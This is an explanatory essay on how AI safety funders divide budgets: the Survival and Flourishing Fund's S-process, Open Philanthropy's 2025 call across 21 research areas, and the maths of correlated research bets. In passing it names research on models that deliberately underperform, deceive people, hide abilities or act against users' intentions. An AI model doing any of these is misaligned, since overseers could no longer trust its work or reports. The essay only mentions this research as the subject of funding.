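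AI Safety Research Fund, a proposed funder of individuals and new organisations, rejects cost-effectiveness estimates. In its plan, it calls them "often meaningless" and says that people mostly use them to justify intuitions they already had. This can easily happen with a chain of four guesses, because a small change to each can move an idea to the top. A team can make this less likely by writing down its estimates before seeing the ranking and by having someone else supply the probabilities.

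Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* raises a deeper problem with expected value, which is that a large enough value can make up for any outcome's improbability. If somebody claims that B would be worth 20,000 units instead of 2,000, its chance of success can fall to 0.5% without changing its score. Some people reasonably prefer projects whose probabilities rest on good evidence, and may choose A even when B has the higher expected value.

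Omitted harms are a more practical concern for safety research. The QARY formula has no separate term for the harm done when research helps developers build more capable models. If a successful version of B caused 1,000 units of harm in this way, its net value would fall from 2,000 to 1,000 units, and it would tie with A.

Failure can also do harm. A method that seems to read a model's goals but doesn't could persuade a developer to release a dangerous system. Since B is 19 times as likely to fail as to succeed, an average harm of only about 105 units per failure would cancel its expected benefit. The team would miss this risk if it counted only good outcomes, so it should include harm in every estimate, even when the number is a rough guess.

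## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: dividing a budget by marginal value

An expected value shows what a finished project is worth, but a funder also has to decide how large each grant should be. Each extra month of work usually adds less than the one before (diminishing returns), so the top-ranked idea can be the best use of the first £10,000 but a poor use of a tenth £10,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has built its grant process around this problem. It advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the main donors to AI safety work, on which grants to make.

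### Ten months for A, B and C

Suppose the invented team can split its 10 months freely, and that x months of work on an idea yield this much value:

- A (test for deliberate underperformance): 5 × ln(1 + x)
- B (reading goals from a model's internals): 3 × ln(1 + x)
- C (repeat of a monitoring result): 2 × ln(1 + x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as x grows. The curves are new assumptions and are not based on the team's earlier ratings and estimates, in which a successful B was worth far more than A.

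The marginal value of more work on A is the slope of its curve, 5 ÷ (1 + x). At the start, work is worth 5 units per month on A, 3 on B and 2 on C, so the team begins with A. After two-thirds of a month, A's marginal value has dropped to 3, the same as B's. By the time the team has spent 1.5 months on A and half a month on B, both marginal values are down to 2, the same as C's, so the team starts C too. From then on, the team divides its time so that all three marginal values stay equal as they fall.

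They stay equal only if the three values of 1 + x are in the ratio 5:3:2. Those values add up to 13 (the 10 months plus 1 for each idea), so they are 6.5, 3.9 and 2.6.

| Idea | Months | Value (units) | Marginal value at the end (units per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 9.4 | 0.77 |
| B | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.77 |
| Total | 10 | 15.4 | |

Spending all 10 months on A would yield only 12.0 units. Even swapping A's and C's shares would yield 12.6, and an equal three-way split would yield 14.7. With curves like these, a rough division gets most of the benefit.

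The best division also depends on the budget. A team with two months should give C nothing, while a team with 10 months should give it 1.6, even though the three ideas rank in the same order in both cases.

The team estimated earlier that B would take 10 months. If B produces nothing until it is finished, the 2.9 months it gets in the table are wasted and the plan yields 11.3 units, less than A alone. If the team allocated time in small steps, it would never start such a project, however valuable the finished result, because the first month adds nothing. It has to compare all of B with the best other use of those 10 months.

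### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for simulation, because a program shows the participants how different inputs would change the grants. The people who judge applications are called recommenders, and a round works roughly like this:

1. Applicants ask for a Speculation Grant, a faster payment that a trusted person can approve before the round ends. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
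2. Each recommender draws a marginal value curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In 2021, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between.
3. The recommenders read one another's notes, meet to discuss the applications and revise their curves. The program points out where they disagree most.
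4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
5. The program hands out the money in small steps, $1,000 at a time in 2021. At each step, one recommender's money goes to the application that has the highest remaining value on that person's curves.
6. The funder reviews the result, can adjust it and has the final say.

The fifth step applies the same calculation used for A, B and C, but with several recommenders' curves instead of one. A grant from one recommender moves the applicant further along every recommender's curve, so the others are less inclined to add to that grant.

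Recommenders don't need to agree on a unit of value, which avoids one of the hardest problems in expected-value models. If one of them doubles every value on their curves, their money still goes to the same applicants, because only the comparisons between applicants matter. The drawback is that the program can't compare the value of one recommender's favourite with that of another's.

The software also doesn't allow a curve to rise, so a recommender can't show that a project needs $300,000 before it achieves anything. Diminishing returns are a fair assumption for an established organisation that would use extra money to hire its next-best candidate, but less so for a new laboratory or a single large experiment.

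### The $34 million round

The 12 recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in grants, more than the $10–20 million the fund had expected (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The main 2024 round also exceeded its estimate, at $19.86 million (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million and announce its recommendations in the autumn.

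Most of the money goes to work on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 recipients by the work described on their websites and put AI funding at about $29.4 million, or 86% of the total. The share could be anywhere from 82% to 89%, depending on how much of the money for mixed organisations went to AI. These figures include policy groups and a centre for AI journalism, so the share for technical safety research is smaller.

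The fund supports organisations and projects rather than ideas alone. Most of the 2025 grants are for general support, and independent researchers can apply only through a host organisation. A recommender's curve therefore reflects the quality of the ideas, the quality of the staff and their other funding. The process could help a funder decide how much to give the invented team, but the team would still have to decide how to divide its time among A, B and C.

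Unlike a ranked list, the curves can also be used to work out where additional money should go. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its program with larger budgets. With another $5 million, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would get an extra $780,000, and METR, which tests what AI models can do, would get an extra $220,000. With another $15 million, SecureBio's extra funding would rise only to $950,000, while METR's would reach $1.21 million. Part of the difference may come from the simulation, because the fund used a different rule to share the last $10 million among recommenders.

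### One enthusiast against an average score

Suppose six recommenders score two applicants from 1 to 10. The first applicant gets a 9 from one recommender and a 2 from each of the others, for an average of 3.2. The second gets a 5 from all six. A funder who ranks by average score will prefer the second and may well reject the first. In the S-process, the recommender who gave the 9 can fund the first applicant without persuading anyone else.

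The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) explains that the process intentionally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them agree on.

The 2025 results allow a rough comparison with averaging. The recommenders were divided into a Main Track of six people, a Freedom Track of three, which looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and a Fairness Track of three, which looked for ways to help disadvantaged people benefit from AI. The fund also added a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which directed $3.58 million using an average of everyone's curves. The table shows who supported four of the larger recipients.

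| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS, a research organisation | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR AI, a safety research organisation | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

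MIRI and PIBBSS each got at least 97% of their money from one track and nothing from the simulated average, which provided the largest share of the money for the other two organisations. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 30 were funded entirely by one track, and 57 got nothing from the simulated average.

These figures don't show that an average would have rejected all 57. The simulated recommender controlled only about a tenth of the money, and there was less reason for it to support applicants that others had already funded. The results are published by track, so outsiders can't tell whether one person or all three were enthusiastic about MIRI. Most of the money for MIRI and PIBBSS was in matching pledges, which they receive only if other donors give too, and the program favoured applicants who accepted this condition.

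There are good reasons to let one supporter decide. In TASTE, researchers who read the same proposals agreed on the better one only about half the time, so a low average score may mostly reflect who happened to read the application. Averaging also favours proposals that nobody minds over unusual ones that divide opinion. One recommender may know the topic far better than the other five. Grants are also less likely to fail together when recommenders back different approaches.

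The objection is that the most over-optimistic judge decides. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the most generous of several judges instead of the highest-rated of several ideas. The S-process gives no extra influence to a recommender who overrates every applicant equally, but it doesn't protect against one who badly overrates a single applicant.

The invented team's curves show how little a sceptic's opinion can affect the allocation. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct five of the 10 months. Ana accepts all three curves. Ben accepts those for A and C but thinks B is worthless, so he puts his five months into A and C. Ana can then spend 2.9 months on B and use her other 2.1 to top up A and C. A, B and C end up with 5.5, 2.9 and 1.6 months, the same split Ana would have chosen if she had controlled all 10.

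If the program averaged their curves instead, B's curve would be 1.5 × ln(1 + x) and B would get only 1.3 months. The table gives the total value of each division, depending on who is right about B.

| Method | Ana is right | Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each directs half the months | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| One division based on averaged curves | 14.9 | 12.4 |

With these numbers, letting Ana and Ben each direct half beats averaging only if the chance that Ana is right is above about 71%. The argument for the S-process therefore depends on enthusiasts usually knowing something that sceptics don't. TASTE gives little reason to assume this from enthusiasm alone.

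### What can stop a bad grant

The funder's main safeguard is choosing how much money each recommender directs. If Ana controlled only two of the 10 months, B would get slightly less than two. Tallinn's choices made a large difference in 2025. The three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each, though the fund had planned only $2–4 million for the whole track. Main Track recommenders directed an average of $2.5 million, and Fairness Track recommenders $0.6 million. Tallinn's trust in particular recommenders probably affected the results as much as their opinions of the applicants did.

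Discussion is another safeguard, because a recommender can lower a curve after hearing an objection. The funder can also refuse a grant at the end. In 2022, recommenders who objected to certain grants could at least say so publicly, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

Recommenders have no formal way to block a grant they consider harmful. In 2021 the lowest value they could enter was zero, so they could not rate a harmful project lower than a useless one. One recommender in that round thought a funded AI project was clearly harmful but could not stop it. They suggested allowing negative values and showing them prominently to the other recommenders. This would be a sensible change for safety research, where even successful projects can do harm.

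The 2021 round began with a weaker kind of veto, under which a single objection would keep a grant off the public list but wouldn't stop the payment. The recommenders agreed unanimously to give up this veto, partly because anyone who had it and didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every grant on the list.

### Reports from people who took part

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) calls the recommenders' work "highly time constrained". Mowshowitz worked far more than the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. The precise curves can hide how little research is behind them. One recommender said that in 2021 some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation.

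The curves also introduced errors in that round. By default, the program assumed that the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. Suppose a recommender funds every applicant until another dollar is worth half as much as the first. An applicant who could use $200,000 gets $100,000, while one who convincingly argues they could use $400,000 gets $200,000, even if their first dollars are equally valuable. Applicants therefore had a reason to ask for more than they needed.

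The 2021 recommenders also entered values that were much too close together if some applicants were 10 or 100 times as valuable as others. ICE's 1-to-10 scale has the same weakness. Compressing the values did less harm in 2021 because money was plentiful. Mowshowitz struggled to find enough worthy applicants that year but had more than he could support by 2025. These errors matter more when money is scarce, because small differences between curves then decide who gets it.

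A round takes six to eight months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants who want to reapply that new recommenders may judge their application differently. Speculation Grants, which are made in advance of the full process, give a limited measure of this disagreement. In 2025, seven applicants had already been promised or paid more than the full process then recommended. The excess totalled $590,000. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received about $434,000, but the recommenders settled on $289,000.

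Some applicants have also disputed the recommenders' judgement. In 2021, ALLFED, which works on food supplies after global disasters, lost some support because a recommender thought it had overestimated the yearly chance of nuclear war. ALLFED replied that the estimate in its source already accounted for the long period without a nuclear war. It later lowered its own estimate and found that its main conclusion still held.

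Recommenders have to declare conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether to exclude them from a decision. Excluded recommenders can't fund the applicant, though they can answer questions about it. One strong supporter can be enough to get an applicant funded, and the people who know an applicant best are often its most likely supporters, so excluding them can hurt its chances. A recommender excluded from one decision in 2021 agreed with the exclusion but believed it had cost the applicant a good deal of money. Personal connections still helped in that round, since recommenders who had no time to investigate tended to trust people they knew.

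*URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes the funder, Tallinn, as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 round, presents this as a way to turn AI profits into safety work. It also means that someone with a large stake in an AI company has the final say over grants to groups that test or criticise such companies.

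Other donors are now adopting the method. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new platform that uses the S-process for many funders at once and expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Mowshowitz considers the process imperfect but good enough that people can enter their honest opinions, and he thinks attempts to manipulate it would be obvious. He is one of the platform's evaluators, so he isn't neutral. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to recommend spending now rather than waiting for better applicants.

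The fund doesn't appear to have published a study of whether its recommenders' curves predicted what recipients achieved. It could start with the 2025 round by having independent reviewers compare, in a few years, the 30 applicants that only one track supported with the 31 that also received money under the simulated average. The reviewers wouldn't know which group each applicant was in. If the single-track grants produced more outstanding successes, that would support trusting enthusiasts, even if more of those grants also failed.

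## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call: spreading grants over 21 research areas

Diminishing returns are one reason to divide a budget. Another is that whole lines of research depend on assumptions nobody can check yet, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align, and which kind of failure is most likely. If all of a funder's grants rely on the same assumption, they will all fail if it turns out to be false.

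Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, invited proposals for technical research in 21 areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It had about $40 million to spend over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, which it said was to reflect its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

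### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy grouped the 21 research areas into five clusters. It starred its eight favourite areas and put a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar.

| Cluster | Aim of the research | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Find and fix the situations in which a model breaks its rules | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Learn when models deceive people or hide their abilities | 5 | 2 | 0 |
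| Model transparency | Use a model's internal activity to predict, monitor or change its behaviour | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Predict behaviour without understanding every detail of a model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | Clarify the risks of powerful AI, or find new ways to align systems far more capable than people | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy staff, who drew up the list with technical advisers, said it was biased towards areas their grant evaluators knew and was not meant to be an objective list of the most important ones. The list left out tests for dangerous capabilities, which did very well in the IAPS ranking, because Open Philanthropy had a separate call for work on capability evaluations.

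The bias towards familiar areas continued after the list was published. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) describes Jake Mendel's first year as one of the funder's technical grantmakers. A colleague commented that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), because the colleague knew those fields less well. The colleague suspects that the team is neglecting other fields of similar size for the same reason. A funder can therefore widen its portfolio by hiring someone who knows a missing field, an option that scoring formulas leave out.

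The invented team could have applied with any of its three ideas. Idea A, the test for deliberate underperformance, fits an unstarred area on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Idea B, the method for reading a model's goals, belongs to the transparency cluster, where only practical uses of interpretability are starred. Idea C replicates a published monitoring result. A separate guide from Open Philanthropy (2025) suggests a similar replication in a starred area, to check whether a standard training method fails to remove behaviours that researchers have hidden in a model. The stars don't indicate how ambitious a project should be.

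### From a 300-word pitch to a grant

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to submit a full proposal and aimed to decide within about two months after that. A short video call was usually enough for a small grant, but larger grants needed more discussion. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing to a new organisation.

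The guide sets conditions for each area instead of one list of weighted criteria. For example, a team that wants to make a model forget dangerous knowledge must test its method against an attacker who can alter the model's weights. The guide also lists preferences, which applicants don't have to meet. For research on jailbreaks and accidental misbehaviour, Open Philanthropy required proposals to focus on models that competently pursue a forbidden goal, and preferred cases where nobody had asked the model to misbehave.

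Within these conditions, Coefficient Giving expects to rely significantly on grantmakers' "inside views" of grants and often of entire research agendas, according to its 2025 job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. The funder had only three technical grantmakers at the time and had to "aggressively triage" proposals.

UK AISI's Alignment Project gave any one person less influence, because expert reviewers and a moderation board judged its shortlist. It also compared applications in a single round, whereas Open Philanthropy decided on each as it arrived. Rolling decisions are faster, but the funder has to guess what later applicants will offer. Open Philanthropy warned that its bar would rise in August and September, as staff moved to other work, so a proposal that would have succeeded in May could fail in September.

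According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project and said this would increase the number of teams funded without affecting how the Institute chose them. The funded projects are in eight countries, and the Institute also offers them computing and mentorship. If they received the whole fund, their average grant would be £450,000.

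Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, pitching topics to researchers and encouraging applicants to aim higher. He objects to the idea that grantmakers mainly sort the proposals they receive. One applicant asked him for $10,000 of computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave that applicant and a colleague $1 million for a more ambitious project in software verification, and they went on to found a company. None of the scoring methods would have led to that project, because it did not exist when the applicant first asked for money.

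The funder does consider importance, neglectedness and tractability when it looks for projects to start. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with the team, lists interviewing outside experts and then writing assessments of a possible project on these three criteria as part of the work. The assessments help the team decide what to ask for, before there is a proposal to score.

### More than 200 grants

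In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits the call with helping to more than triple the team's giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The team made more than 200 grants. Berger doesn't give separate totals for the call or its 21 areas, so the letter doesn't show how evenly the money was spread across them.

Some of the grants are public. Good Ventures, the funder's main financial partner, lists $1.1 million for Redwood Research to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. TDAI (2025), a data institute at Ohio State University, reports two grants to Huan Sun, a computer scientist there. One funds research on how AI agents that operate computers can act against a user's intentions even without harmful input. This closely matches the preference for accidental misbehaviour in one of the starred areas.

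Spreading money over many small projects quickly uses up a small team's limited time. If three people had handled all of the more than 200 grants, each would have completed more than one a week, on top of looking for new applicants.

### Lines that fail together

Suppose two lines of research each have a 30% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is still only 30%. For a correlation of ρ between the two outcomes, the chance is:

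0.51 − 0.21ρ

The correlation often comes from a shared assumption. Suppose a group of methods can work only if future AI systems resemble today's, and there is a 50% chance that they will. If they do, each method has an independent 60% chance of success. Each method's overall chance is then 30%, but adding more of them helps much less than it would if their overall chances were independent.

| Lines funded | Chance that at least one succeeds |
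|---|---|
| One line | 30% |
| Two independent lines | 51% |
| Two lines that need the same assumption | 42% |
| Ten independent lines | 97% |
| Ten lines that need the same assumption | 50% |
| Two lines, one needing the assumption to be true and one needing it to be false, each with a 30% chance | 60% |
| Nine lines that need the assumption to be true, plus one with a 10% chance that needs it to be false | 60% |

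If ten research lines share an assumption, their overall chance of success can't exceed the chance that the assumption is true. In the last row, the funder replaces one of them with a line that has only a third of its chance of success and would rank last on individual merit, yet the overall chance rises from 50% to 60%.

The 21 areas also share some assumptions. Open Philanthropy required every project to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. It also warned that many techniques for making early advanced AI safe rely on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people, and could break down in more capable systems. But it set a high bar for proposals in the area most directly concerned with that problem, new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. That may have been right if few such proposals were any good, but it still left the portfolio less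 diverse than the number of areas suggests.

In a 2017 blog post, *Portfolio approach to AI safety research*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that because nobody knew how advanced AI would be designed, different teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some would be right. One of her examples was whether future systems would resemble current ones. The more closely someone expects them to, the more reason they have to run experiments on today's models rather than work on theory. Language models have since led more people to expect a close resemblance, but it remains uncertain how far today's results will apply to much more capable systems.

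Krakovna's argument is strongest when one success is enough. Both the independent pair and the pair that always fails together produce 0.6 successes on average, so if a second success is worth as much as the first, correlation doesn't affect expected value. Spreading helps when the second success adds less, for example because one reliable way to supervise advanced AI would prevent most of the harm that a second would also prevent.

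Splitting the budget also helps only if each line of research keeps a reasonable chance of success. If the full budget gives one line a 30% chance, half the budget must give each of two independent lines at least a 16.3% chance to match the 30% chance of at least one success, because 1 − (1 − 0.163)² is about 30%. If halving the budget also halves the chance, to 15%, the funder does slightly better by backing one line. If the two lines always fail together, splitting the money never raises the chance of at least one success.

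### Betting on several worldviews

Open Philanthropy had already applied similar reasoning to its whole budget. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. For example, one worldview might hold that preventing human extinction matters far more than anything else, while another might give much more weight to animal suffering. Karnofsky proposed putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organisation found highly plausible.

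One reason he gave is that the best grants under each worldview may be far better than the hundredth-best grant under the favourite one. Another is that working in several fields builds knowledge the funder can use if it changes its mind, and makes the funder useful to donors with different values. He also imagined the worldviews as people who don't yet know which of them will control the most money, and who might agree in advance that each should get a fair share.

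Berger still describes the funder's work on AI as "spreading our bets", without relying on a single theory of how to make AI go well. The funder now also hedges on when transformative AI will arrive. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), one team plans for the possibility that it arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams cover different subjects and plan for a range of possible dates.

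Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) shows that giving each cause a fixed sum every year can leave every cause worse off than it needs to be. Suppose a funder gives research lines X and Y $10 million each a year for two years. The invented figures below show what the last $1 million achieves, in units that can't be compared between the lines.

| Year | Last $1 million in X | Last $1 million in Y |
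|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 units of X | 5 units of Y |
| 2 | 2 units of X | 8 units of Y |

If the funder moves $1 million from Y to X in the first year and moves it back in the second, X gains about 5 units and then loses 2, while Y loses 5 and then gains 8. Both end up 3 units ahead, so supporters of either line should welcome the change. A fixed share would have protected X's funding in a year when good ideas for X had run out.

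This argument counts strongly against rigid shares but only weakly against diversification. The funder could save each line's money for a better year or trade money between the lines, but it would need to predict how good future proposals will be, which is hard in a young field. Berger says the organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. The stars and daggers are also more flexible than fixed shares, since the funder could still support an excellent proposal in a dagger area or reject a poor one in a starred area.

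A commenter on Mendel's post makes a different criticism, arguing that most of the funder's grantmakers, though not Mendel, lack a good understanding of the hardest parts of alignment and so rarely fund the work that people with that understanding consider most useful. The commenter would let experienced researchers give out some of the money. If the commenter is right, a funder's grants can cover many topics and still reflect a narrow set of views. Outside grantmakers would help only if they disagreed with the staff.

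### Computing the division

Rethink Priorities has tried to make such choices more systematic with its Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund, which divide money among funds and causes rather than research ideas.

The Donor Compass scores show why the rule for combining views matters. The biosecurity fund scores far above global health on ordinary expected value, but far below it when the model discounts the best outcomes. If a donor takes a weighted average of the two sets of scores and funds the highest scorer, a small change in the weights can move the entire budget. Biosecurity gets all the money when ordinary expected value has more than about 4.4% of the weight, and global health gets it all below that.

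If the donor instead splits the money 60–40 between the two views and gives each share to the fund that comes first under that view, 60% goes to biosecurity and 40% to global health. This rule is much less sensitive to extreme numbers. It still doesn't guarantee a broad portfolio, because the AI safety fund comes first under neither view and would get nothing. To apply the same rule to research ideas, a funder would first have to estimate each idea's value under each assumption, and safety researchers find those estimates the hardest to make.

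### The case for concentrating

A small funder has less reason to diversify its own grants because they are only a small part of the field's spending. Suppose other funders spend $500 million, with 90% going to research line X and 10% to line Y, and the best split would be 80–20. A funder with $5 million should give it all to Y, which would bring the field closer to that split by raising Y's share of the total to 10.9%. If the funder instead split its own grants 80–20, Y would get only $1 million and its share would rise to just 10.1%.

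Some funders do choose a niche. EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, says in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that its new fund will make fast, early-stage grants and tolerate failure. EA Funds hopes this will give larger donors more organisations to support later.

The largest funder can't rely on others to diversify, because if one organisation provides most of the money, the field is likely to neglect whatever that organisation overlooks. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total for the funders it lists. Under the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, Coefficient Giving would give $1 billion, but its share would fall to about 56%. These figures are rough, partly because some money may be counted twice.

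Small funders also have to know what others are paying for. Two of them might spot the same gap and both fill it, or neither might fill it because each assumes the other will. And if they all read the same research and trust the same advisers, their best guesses won't produce a diverse field. A small funder that wants to rely on others for diversity should check that somebody is backing the other assumptions.

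Some projects produce nothing below a minimum size, which is another reason to concentrate funding. If ten funders each give a different project a tenth of its cost, all ten projects may produce nothing. Coefficient Giving has moved towards larger grants in 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That sum is slightly more than the funder's technical safety team gave to all its grantees in 2025.

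Small grants can help a funder find out what deserves a large one. Berger points to MATS, which began as a student side project and received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each. Berger chose this example after it had succeeded, and doesn't say how many similar grants failed. Still, it suggests that a funder could sensibly make many small grants first, then larger ones to the projects that do well. That approach suits work that can start small, but not a laboratory that needs its full budget from the first day.

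The invented team is like a small funder. With only 10 months of work, it doesn't need to hedge against every view of how AI will develop. If many groups are already running monitoring experiments and almost nobody is trying to read a model's goals, that favours B, even if the team thinks B is less likely to work. But B needs all 10 months, so the team should first check that nobody else is about to do the same thing.
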